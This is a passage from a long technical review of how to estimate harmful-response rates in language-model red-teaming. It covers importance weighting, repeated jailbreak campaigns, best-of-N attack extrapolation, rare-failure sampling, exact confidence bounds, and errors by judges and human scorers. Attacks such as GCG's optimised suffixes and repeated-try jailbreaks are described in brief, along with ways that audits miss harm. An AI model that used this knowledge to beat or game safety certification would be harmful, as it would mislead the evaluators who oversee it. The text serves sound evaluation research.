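If the generator has only a very small chance of producing some requests, the condition is met but the estimate is imprecise. Suppose 1% of reference requests are in a language that the generator uses once in 10,000 prompts, and the model responds harmfully to 40% of them. These requests contribute 0.4 percentage points to the reference rate, and each has a weight of 100. About 90% of campaigns with 1,000 prompts would contain no requests in that language, and neither the estimate nor its estimated standard error would reveal the gap. In the other campaigns, each harmful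 response in that language would add ten percentage points to the estimate. The true standard error from this language alone is about two percentage points.

The observed weights don't reveal the problem, because the largest weights belong to prompts that were never sampled. Drawing a fixed share of the prompts from the reference distribution is safer. If that share is 20%, no weight can exceed 5, and the standard error from the rare language falls from 2 points to about 0.4.

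If the campaign could never have written some of the reference requests, its data cannot determine the overall rate, however much is collected. Suppose the generator writes only in English and 5% of reference requests are in other languages. If the rate for the English requests is 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95%, if the model never fails in other languages, to 5.95%, if it always does. More English prompts would make the estimate of the English rate more precise but would not narrow this five-point range.

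Kaur draws the same conclusion about tests that find no harmful responses. Such a result puts no upper limit on the deployment rate unless something links the two distributions, because the harm may be concentrated in requests that are rare in the test but common in deployment. A cap on the weights is one such link. For example, if no request is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment rate is at most ten times the test rate.

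### Campaigns by free-form attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from people who could write whatever they liked. On average, they reported success about 35% of the time. Human scores and AIPW could correct these reports, but the corrected rate would still describe only those 38,961 attacks, made by those people with that interface against those models.

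Weighting the prompts by category doesn't solve this, because attackers improve their prompts within each category. If the attackers in the role-play example had refined the ordinary requests until 2% succeeded instead of 0.5%, the weighted estimate would be 2.38% instead of 0.895%, even with correct category weights.

To estimate what the same kind of attacker would achieve next time, an evaluator has to run several campaigns. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial rather than a hundred. Each independent trial needs a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Suppose five campaigns of 1,000 responses each have harmful shares of 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 30%. Their average is 15%, and a 95% interval based on the spread between campaigns runs from about 2% to 28%. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent would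 give 14% to 16%. This problem doesn't arise for picks from a fixed pool with logged probabilities.

Evaluators may also want to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate attack success from 100 tries per request to 1,000. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per try, that these chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and that tries are independent. The share of requests for which all N tries fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), with α estimated from the data. If all 100 tries fail for 40% of requests and α is 0.4, all 1,000 should fail for about 16%.

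The paper gives the average error of these predictions as 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fit applies to one combination of attacker, tested model, judge and set of requests, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may change with different requests. An attacker who learns from refusals would also break the assumption that tries are independent.

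### Rare harmful responses to a given prompt

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful response on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any attack wording. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next token, an automated judge rated its responses harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random tries per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them.

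Several papers from 2026 estimate such rates without sampling thousands of responses to every prompt. Most use importance sampling, applying the p/q weights to responses instead of prompts. They sample from a model modified to fail more often and weight each failure by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the modified one. Anyone with both models' token probabilities can calculate this ratio.

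Angell and colleagues modify the model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful responses, while Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses and exaggerates the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities. It uses weighting, but also measures how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration decreases and extrapolates that trend to the tested model.

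Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use splitting. They generate many responses in stages, and at each stage they copy some partial responses that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. If a partial response with a weight of 1/1,000 becomes four copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/4,000, so the total weight is unchanged. The estimate is unbiased even if the guesses about which responses will become harmful are poor.

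| Study | Event | Rate | Saving over direct sampling | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to harmful requests | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 direct samples per prompt |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | Down to about 10⁻⁵ | About 1,000 labels instead of hundreds of thousands | Direct counts with at least 5 failures |
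| Yang and colleagues | A chosen token appears | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest events | Rates calculated from next-token probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to 2.2 times fewer samples | About 1 million direct samples |

The largest saving was for the event that least resembles harmful output. Yang and colleagues chose tokens as events because they could calculate the true rates accurately, and they used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. When the event required three tokens, the saving was at most 35-fold, and for the more common events, training the modified model took more compute than direct sampling would have. Angell and colleagues studied actual harmful requests, but their check is weak for the rarest failures because 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average when the rate is 10⁻⁴.

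Liu and colleagues also tested their method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The spread of their estimates over five runs implies no gain over direct sampling for disinformation or hate, where about 3% to 4% of responses were harmful. For requests about illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, the same calculation gives about a fivefold gain. Five runs are too few to measure these gains precisely, but it makes sense that splitting helps most when failures are rarest.

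Overlap matters here too. Yang and colleagues show that the estimate's variance, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where N is the number of samples, r is the modified model's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly the modification amplifies different failures. D is zero if it amplifies them all equally. With 500 samples and r = 0.5, the standard error is then about 4% of the true rate. But suppose the tested model fails in two equally common ways, and one of them makes up only 1% of the modified model's failures. D is then about 24, and the standard error rises to 31%.

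Reichherzer and colleagues observed a much worse case. In direct sampling, a model wrote a certain kind of insecure code about once in 8,000 tries. The modified model's sample contained other failures but none of the faulty programs found by direct sampling. Two versions of importance sampling gave estimates about 60 and 80 times too low, with narrow intervals. Extrapolation came within a third of the direct count. Extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three in 37 of the 41 test cases, but in one case with poor overlap the estimate was eight times too low.

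A modified model may also learn the judge's definition of harm instead of the human scorers' definition. Liu and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by reusing samples collected for one definition of a toxic story to estimate the rate under a broader one. The broader definition raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The reused importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because the modified model had seldom generated the newly included stories, while the best splitting estimates were within about 2% of the true rate. A modified model tuned to the judge will likewise tend to leave out harms that human scorers count but the judge misses.

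At these rates, one false alarm per 1,000 harmless responses makes a true rate of 0.01% look like 0.11%. An evaluator could correct this error with human scores and the weighted AIPW formula. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes, but their estimates still measure how often the judge flags a response as harmful.

### When the prompt varies as well

All these methods estimate a separate rate for each prompt, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or adding an attack. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording.

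An evaluator can draw prompts from a stated distribution, estimate each prompt's rate and average the results, but the average is unreliable when rates differ this much between prompts. Suppose one wording in 1,000 has a rate of 28% and the rest have rates close to zero. The overall rate is 0.028%, but 90% of samples of 100 wordings would miss the wording with the 28% rate, however precisely the evaluator measured the others.

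*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does vary the prompts. It uses a benchmark from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which inputs are drawn at random from eight stated distributions and the task is to estimate how often the model gives a particular token the highest probability. The true rates, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from running about 4 billion inputs through each of three very small models.

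Importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero because it never found an input that triggered the token. Parulekar and Liu instead split the event into steps, so that a rate of one in a million might become six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. They do this with an approximate model of the network's internal activations, which avoids most zero estimates but can introduce bias. A single token from a four-layer model is very different from a harmful answer by a deployed assistant, and none of the papers shows that these methods can estimate a harmful-output rate over realistic attack prompts.

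### Is a high success rate evidence of danger?

Kaur argues that the strength of evidence from a red-team evaluation should be measured by how much the result should change the odds that a model is unsafe, not by the attack success rate. If a campaign has probability u of finding harm in an unsafe model and probability s of finding it in an acceptable one, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − u)/(1 − s). Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

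If a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model (u) and a 10% chance against an acceptable one (s), finding nothing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to one ninth of their previous value, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. With u at 90% and s at 85%, the odds fall only to two thirds of their previous value, or 0.58 bits. If both are 90%, finding nothing provides no evidence. Because u is the same in all three cases, it can't determine the strength of the evidence alone. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from real campaigns.

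The argument is sound, but it shows only that a success rate is incomplete by itself. Comparing the tested model's rate with u and s would indicate whether that model is more like an unsafe one or an acceptable one. An evaluator should therefore run the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable, and report all three rates. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build the unsafe kind of model but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against it. Finding s is harder because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. For Kaur's fixed tests, an acceptable model is one with a low enough harm rate, so the argument still depends on estimating harm rates.

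Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh a single failure, but both can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If unsafe models have a harm rate of 1% and acceptable ones 0.5%, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times. Zero failures and one failure therefore both suggest the lower rate. The clean result is stronger evidence for it, at 3.8 bits against 2.8, but it doesn't outweigh the single failure, because that failure isn't evidence of danger.

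The judge's false alarms strengthen Kaur's case against raw success rates. Suppose a campaign of 200 attempts elicits harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the judge also independently flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one response from about 99% of unsafe models and 88% of acceptable ones. A success reported by the judge then provides only 0.17 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe. If people read the flagged responses and discard the false alarms, a success provides 3.17 bits.

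## Does the interval hold when failures are rare?

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many studies, but an evaluator runs one study and reports one interval. If the judge misses only a handful of harmful responses, the human scorers in most studies will read none of them. The estimate and its reported error will then both be too low.

### A zero-width interval around the wrong number

In the running example, 90 of the 288 flagged responses are harmful, and so are 10 of the 9,712 unflagged ones. Suppose people score all 288 flagged responses and exactly 212 unflagged ones, drawn at random. The result depends on how many of the ten harmful unflagged responses are among those 212.

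| Missed harms found | Share of studies | Estimate | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.90% | 0.90% to 0.90% |
| 1 | 18% | 1.36% | 0.47% to 2.25% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.82% | 0.56% to 3.07% |

The estimates average 1.00%, the true rate among these 10,000 responses, but the 95% interval contains that rate in only about 20% of studies. In the other 80%, all 212 unflagged responses that people read have the same score, so their estimated variance is zero. The flagged responses add no error because people read all of them. Finding one missed harm raises the estimate by 0.46 percentage points, because each unflagged response that people read represents about 46 responses.

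If the evaluator wants the rate for the pool that the prompts came from, the interval after a study that finds no missed harm is 0.71% to 1.09%. This interval contains 1%, but its width accounts only for chance in drawing the prompts, not for possible harm among the 9,500 unread responses.

Plain random samples have a milder version of this problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the normal interval for a proportion has zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, but few of those true values were close to zero. With 500 uniformly sampled responses and a true rate of 1%, the normal interval's coverage is about 87%, and nearly all the misses come from studies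 that find two or fewer harmful responses.

A small-sample correction to the standard error doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues' interval already included one in their card-fraud test, and coverage still fell to 64.6%. The correction adds a multiple of the squared, weighted prediction errors observed so far, which stays small until the study draws one of the badly mispredicted frauds. They excluded the dataset from their efficiency comparisons because a narrow interval isn't useful if it misses the true rate too often.

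### Why a bootstrap cannot fill the gap

The bootstrap is a common alternative to the normal formula. It draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time and uses the spread of the results as the interval. If all 212 unflagged responses in the data are harmless, they are harmless in every resample too, so every estimate is 0.90% and the interval has zero width.

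Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they estimate how much human influence has changed the odds of extreme weather. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) explains that the bootstrap fails when a set of simulations contains no extreme event, because "there is no variability in the data".

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an AI evaluation, shows the failure in a case where the true probability was known exactly. It ran a random scheduler on tasks that the scheduler had a 1 in 70 (1.43%) chance of completing. The scheduler completed none in 256 attempts, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval for its overall success rate had zero width. A Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions and keeps some width even when there are no successes, ran up to 1.48% for these tasks and so included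 the true rate.

Some analysts avoid an estimate of zero by adding half a harmful response to the count. In the running example, this would raise the average estimate from 1.00% to about 1.23%, making it biased. Bootstrapping the 212 harmless scores would still give an interval of zero width.

### An exact bound for the unflagged responses

The evaluator can instead calculate how much harm could be hiding among the unflagged responses. If a share u of them were harmful, 212 random draws would all be harmless with probability about

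(1 − u)²¹².

The chance of finding no harmful responses among the unflagged ones checked falls to 5% when their true share, u, is 1.40%. The chance is even lower for higher shares, so the evaluator can rule those out with 95% confidence. A share of 1.40% is about 136 of the 9,712 unflagged responses. Adding the 90 harmful responses that people found among the flagged ones gives an upper limit of 226 in 10,000, or about 2.3%.

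The lower limit of 0.90% comes from counting the harmful responses among the flagged ones, all of which people read. It can't be too high if their scores are correct, so the evaluator can assign the whole 5% risk of error to the upper limit and report 0.90% to 2.3% as a 95% interval.

This is the Clopper–Pearson method, usually called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. It also works when people find harmful responses. If they find one among the 212, the limit for the unflagged group rises to 2.2% and the overall limit to 3.1%.

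The binomial formula assumes that each draw leaves the list unchanged. When items are drawn without replacement from a fixed list, the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) provides simple bounds and sample sizes for this case. Here the exact calculation lowers the maximum number of missed harms only from 136 to 134, but the difference matters more when people read a large part of the list.

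If people read only some of the flagged responses, the flagged and unflagged groups each need their own bound. The evaluator can use a 97.5% upper limit for each, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%. The most precise allocation for this example is 150 flagged and 350 unflagged readings. With that allocation, a typical study in which readers find no harm in the unflagged responses they read would have an overall upper limit of about 2.1%.

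It is a mistake to split the unflagged responses further and bound each piece separately. Suppose they are in four equally common languages, and people read 53 in each and find none harmful. Separate bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence would allow a harmful-response rate of up to 7.9% in each language. Because each language's share of the readings matches its share of the responses, the evaluator can instead pool all 212 readings and keep the 1.4% limit for the group as a whole, though not for any single language.

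### Comparing the intervals

The table shows the results of five methods on the same data. The last three put a one-sided 95% bound on the number of harms in the unflagged group, then add the 90 known harms.

| Method | No missed harm found | One found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90% to 0.90% | 0.47% to 2.25% |
| Bootstrap within each group | 0.90% to 0.90% | 0.90% to 2.27% |
| Wilson | 0.90% to 2.12% | 0.90% to 2.93% |
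| Exact | 0.90% to 2.26% | 0.90% to 3.05% |
| Betting, with stakes capped at half | 0.90% to 3.59% | 0.90% to 4.21% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian ones with a uniform prior, because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) reports that Wilson coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the 95% target, with a low of 89%, while exact coverage was almost always above 95%. It describes the extra width of exact intervals as a modest drawback.

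For a safety claim, the exact limit is worth using even though it is higher than the Wilson limit. The Wilson limit for the unflagged group is 1.26% when people find no harm in 212 readings. If the true share were 1.3%, about 6% of studies would find no harm and report a limit that was too low, which is more than the 5% a 95% limit allows. No method with guaranteed 95% coverage can go below the exact limit of 1.40% after a clean sample of this size. The Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is also 1.40%, after rounding.

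In the betting method described earlier, a gambler who staked everything on each unflagged response being harmless would match the exact bound after 212 harmless responses, but would lose everything on the first harmful one. Practical rules therefore limit the stake. The finite-list interval in the original prediction-powered inference paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues caps it at half the maximum. With that cap, 212 harmless responses rule out only harmful shares above 2.8%.

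*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives versions for draws with and without replacement, and *STaR-Bets* (2025) develops staking rules meant to give tighter bounds in small samples. These methods are useful when people give graded scores between 0 and 1, which the binomial calculation can't handle, or when the evaluator wants to stop early. For yes-or-no scores and a sample size fixed in advance, the exact bound is simpler and, in this example, much tighter.

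### How many responses must people read to certify a low rate?

Certifying a rate means showing, at a stated confidence level, that it is below a threshold. If a random sample contains no harm, the number of readings needed to rule out a share u with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − u),

or roughly 3/u. Medical statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions its use in medicine, where safety claims often rest on the absence of observed adverse events. Ruling out 1% takes 299 harmless responses in a row, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

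A model can be well below the threshold and still fail such a test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that if the true rate is 0.5%, only about 22% of samples of 299 responses would contain no harmful ones.

In the running example, the evaluator already knows that 90 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, so the threshold must be at least 0.9%. The table shows how many unflagged responses people must read, without finding any harmful, to certify different overall rates for these 10,000 responses. The last column assumes that ten of the unflagged responses are actually harmful.

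| Overall rate to certify | Missed harms allowed | Unflagged readings needed | Chance of finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3% | 210 | 136 | 87% |
| At most 2% | 110 | 258 | 76% |
| At most 1.5% | 60 | 464 | 61% |
| At most 1.2% | 30 | 894 | 38% |

As the threshold approaches the true rate, the required sample grows and people become more likely to find a harmful response that the judge missed. It is often better to plan for this with a rule that allows one such response. Certifying a rate below 2% then requires people to read about 410 unflagged responses instead of 258, but the chance of passing rises from 76% to 94%. The evaluator has to choose this rule in advance. Planning to read 258 responses and continuing to 410 after finding a harmful one would give the model two chances to pass, which requires a method that allows for repeated looks, such as a confidence sequence.

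A judge that greatly reduces the standard error may barely lower the upper limit. If people scored 500 responses chosen uniformly and found five harmful ones, the exact upper limit would be about 2.1%, no higher than under either judge-guided design. The judge flags most of the harmful responses, which raises the lower limit, but people still have to read hundreds of unflagged responses to rule out harm it missed.

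*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies a model if the judge flags it clearly less often than it would flag a model exactly at the failure threshold. That comparison rate is calculated from the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate, both estimated from a small set of human scores. The cutoff for certification includes a margin for uncertainty in both estimates. But the part of the margin for missed harm is proportional to TPR × (1 − TPR), using the estimated TPR, so it is zero if the judge happens to catch every harmful response in the human-scored set. At a 1% harm rate, 100 human scores would include one harmful response on average, so this would happen often. One of the paper's main illustrations uses 100 human scores with a failure threshold of 25%, where this is much less likely.

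### Audits with equal numbers of judged successes and failures

Many red-team studies check their judge on a balanced sample, with half the attacks drawn from those it labeled successful and half from those it labeled failures. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents that load "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts). By the judge's labels, SkillSonar cut attack success on the agent model GLM-5 from 48.2% to 10.4% for the kinds of attack used in developing the guard.

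People confirmed 96% of the sampled successes and 100% of the sampled failures. The paper reports the average, 98%, as "balanced audit agreement". A separate audit of the judge that helped build the dataset confirmed 88% of successes and 100% of failures. The paper concludes that the observed errors tend to overstate attack success, but that the 100% figures do not establish zero error in the underlying population.

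If the audit included 50 judged failures and found no successful attacks among them, the exact bound would still allow 5.8% of all judged failures to be successful attacks. With the guard on, judged failures made up 89.6% of runs, so the true success rate could be about 15% instead of 10.4%. The guard would still have prevented most attacks. But for a system with a judged success rate of 1%, the same audit would allow a true rate of almost 7%, so the judged rate would be nearly useless as evidence of safety.

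Balanced audits are especially weak when harm is rare. In the running example, an audit of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses would find no harm in the unflagged half about 95% of the time, even though the judge misses one harmful response in ten. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on audio language models, reports a similar audit of 180 responses in which the only disagreements with the judge were three false alarms. If 90 of the responses were judged failures, this result would at best rule out a miss rate above 3.3%.

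Drawing a random sample from everything the automated check passed and reporting an exact interval is more informative. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) did this in a study of AI-written database queries, where the suspected errors were in the reference answers. Automated tests had never rejected an answer for 305 of the questions. People examined 40 of these and found three defective references. The exact 95% interval for the share of defective references in the group is 1.6% to 20.4%, or roughly 5 to 62 questions.

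### When the human scores are wrong

These intervals, like AIPW itself, take the human scores as correct, so even a small share of scoring errors can dominate a low rate. If people catch every harmful response but wrongly call 1% of harmless ones harmful, a true rate of 1% becomes

1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.99%.

The estimate nearly doubles, no matter how many responses people score. In the design where people read 288 flagged and 212 unflagged responses, they would make about two such mistakes in each group. The two among flagged responses would add only 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, while the two among unflagged responses would add almost a full point because each of those scores represents 46 responses.

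Overlooking harm affects the estimate less than raising false alarms does. If scorers overlooked 10% of harmful responses, a true rate of 1% would come out as 0.9%. Overlooked harm is more dangerous for certification, however, because it makes a model easier to certify. If scorers missed 20% of harmful responses, an upper limit of 2.26% on the measured rate would correspond to a true rate of up to 2.8%. False alarms make certification harder. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that people would score all 212 unflagged responses as harmless falls from 80% to about 10%.

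A score is wrong only relative to a standard, such as the decision a panel of careful reviewers would reach under the written rules. Some disagreements are careless slips, and others arise because the rules are unclear about the case, for instance when a response explains how a historical weapon worked but leaves out the quantities. Better scoring would reduce the slips, but the evaluator has to resolve unclear rules by deciding what the rate should measure.

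### How much do scorers disagree?

Recent safety studies report very different levels of agreement between human raters. Two graduate students in the *JALMBench* audit reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, which is close to perfect agreement. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two authors marked refusals and reached 0.65. That study used the WildGuard classifier as its judge, and the three annotators who had labelled refusals for WildGuard reached 0.72 on a similar measure.

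Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, and had two safety experts label 270 responses. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.692. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 36 responses. It missed harm in 26 of these and raised a false alarm in the other ten. The paper therefore calls its 64.8% attack success rate a conservative lower bound.

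The net difference of 16 responses suggests that the judge's rate was about six points too low. But with roughly 73% of responses labelled unsafe, a kappa of 0.692 implies that the experts disagreed with each other on about 12% of responses, or about 33. That is almost as many as the 36 on which the judge disagreed with the human labels. Another pair of experts might have agreed with the judge on some of those 36, so "lower bound" is too strong.

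In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), one author labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's verdict, then later relabelled 124 of them in a new order. The second label matched the first in 93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. If the mismatches were independent slips, each label had about a 4% chance of being wrong. Errors that frequent would ruin an estimate of a 1% rate, but the grader had contradicted itself or declined to give a score on most of the 618 responses, so the error rate should be lower on ordinary ones.

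On the 341 responses where the grader's five repeated verdicts split, the author agreed with the grader's majority no more often than expected by chance. The author called 494 of the 618 responses harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that these figures describe a deliberately difficult sample, not the whole set of responses.

Kappa, like percent agreement, is a poor guide to the error in a rate. Suppose 1% of responses are truly harmful, and two scorers each flag all of these but also independently flag 1% of harmless responses. They would agree on 98% of responses but have a kappa of only 0.50, because chance agreement is about 96%. The evaluator needs to know how often scorers flag harmless responses, and a high kappa on a balanced audit gives only a rough idea of that.

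### What second readings can correct

Independent scoring errors are fairly easy to correct. If three people score every response and the majority decides, a 1% false-alarm rate falls to 0.03%, and the measured rate in the example falls from 1.99% to 1.03%, but this triples the number of readings. Most of the benefit comes from checking the unflagged responses that the first scorer called harmful. There are only two or three of these among 212, so a panel can study each one closely.

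Rechecking only those responses won't find harm that the first scorer missed, so the evaluator should also send the panel a random sample of the responses that the first scorer called harmless. The same AIPW formula can combine the two stages, with the first score as the prediction and the panel's decision as the human score. However, the weights from the two stages multiply. If the panel rechecks one in ten of the unflagged responses first called harmless, each rechecked response represents about 460, and a single missed harm would add 4.6 percentage points to the estimate. If the panel finds no missed harm, an exact bound is again safer than a normal interval.

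Subtracting an estimated scoring error is less reliable than correcting the scores. The formula that *Noisy but Valid* uses for judges also works for scorers. If the scorers catch all harm, the true rate is (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). Suppose a panel rechecks 300 harmless responses and finds that the first scorers had called three of them harmful. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.2% to 2.9%. A measured rate of 1.99% could then correspond to a true rate from zero to about 1.8%, even before allowing for sampling error in the measured rate.

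Adjudication, in which scorers discuss their disagreements or a third person settles them, helps when one scorer has noticed something the other missed. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the two authors resolved their disagreements by discussion, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had written the response. They were checking whether models from the same pretraining run fail on more similar prompts than models from different runs. The finding held whichever labels they used, with a gap in correlation of 0.144 for one author's original labels, 0.124 for the other's and 0.156 for the agreed labels.

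When scorers agree on a wrong answer, it never goes to adjudication. Two people without chemistry training may both judge a plausible but useless recipe to be dangerous, and a third would probably do the same. If half of the 1% false-alarm rate came from mistakes that all scorers share, a majority vote of three would still give an estimate of about 1.5% when the true rate is 1%. Correcting those mistakes requires a scorer with different knowledge, such as a chemist who can tell whether the recipe would work.

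## Do a judge's errors depend on the model being tested?

The judge in the running example misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. An evaluator who then tests another model, or a new version of the same one, may assume that these error rates still hold. Do they, if both models receive the same kinds of prompt and people apply the same standard of harm?

To tell whether a judge's errors depend on the model being tested, an evaluator has to check the judge against human scores and compare its rates of missed harm and false alarms separately across models. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often a model's responses are harmful. With the error rates above, about 31% of flags are correct when 1% of responses are harmful, and 83% when 10% are. Overall accuracy also depends on how often responses are harmful.

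A judge normally sees only the prompt and the response, so the tested model can affect the judge's errors only through its responses. Two models may refuse in different ways or fail on different requests, and some kinds of response are harder to judge than others.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both respond harmfully to half of the attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each system but reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures imply that the judge misses 24% of A's harmful responses and flags 16% of A's harmless ones. For B, it misses 10% and flags 30%.

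The same error rates could also reverse a ranking. If B's true rate were 40%, its judged rate would be 54%, and B would still look more vulnerable despite being safer. B would look safer only if its true rate were below about 27%.

The numbers above are invented, but this problem has occurred in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. They add that jailbreak studies seldom report a judge's errors separately for each tested model, and they recommend doing so.

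### Comparisons on the same prompts

The cleanest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues. One person labelled every response from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to one attack, so no judge influenced which responses that person read. The attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and both models answered the same 520 requests. The table shows the errors of the two evaluators that disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some of its counts are calculated from the paper's totals.

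| Evaluator | Missed harm, Llama-2 | Missed harm, Llama-3 | False alarms, Llama-2 | False alarms, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 5 of 22 | 16 of 26 | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 15 of 22 | 20 of 26 | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 23% of Llama-2's harmful responses and 62% of Llama-3's. If its true miss rate were the same for both models, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, though it is less surprising to find one such gap among eight evaluators. OpenAI Moderation's false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Llama-2 and 6.9% for Llama-3, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

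Of the 16 Llama-3 responses that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Of OpenAI Moderation's 34 false alarms on Llama-3, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation receives only the response, not the request, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. For each of the other six evaluators, the results for the two models differed by no more than one percentage point, so a judge's errors don't always differ much between models. Both models are old, so the pattern may differ for current ones.

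*A Coin Flip for Safety* covers more models and attacks, but its selection of responses makes the results harder to interpret. It used 100 requests from the HarmBench test set, five attack methods and four open models (two sizes of Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen). The automated judge StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged. By the paper's counts, people called 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.

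The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the harmful request was sent unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma. Averaged over judges, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Changing a judge's cut-off for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. One judge's score for ranking Llama's harmful responses above its harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

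The paper's conclusion that judges are barely better than a coin flip applies to a set of hard cases. StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every harmless response in the set as harmful, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right. It also leaves out any harmful response that StrongREJECT missed. With about 137 responses per combination on average, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of around six points. The 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma is therefore only suggestive, particularly since it was picked as an illustration from many combinations.

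### When errors depend on the attack

Two larger studies found that judges' errors vary greatly with the attack, but did not measure how they vary with the tested model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a program that sends standard attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, producing about 23,000 responses. Garak's built-in evaluators, mostly keyword and pattern rules, disagreed with a Grok-4.1 judge on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

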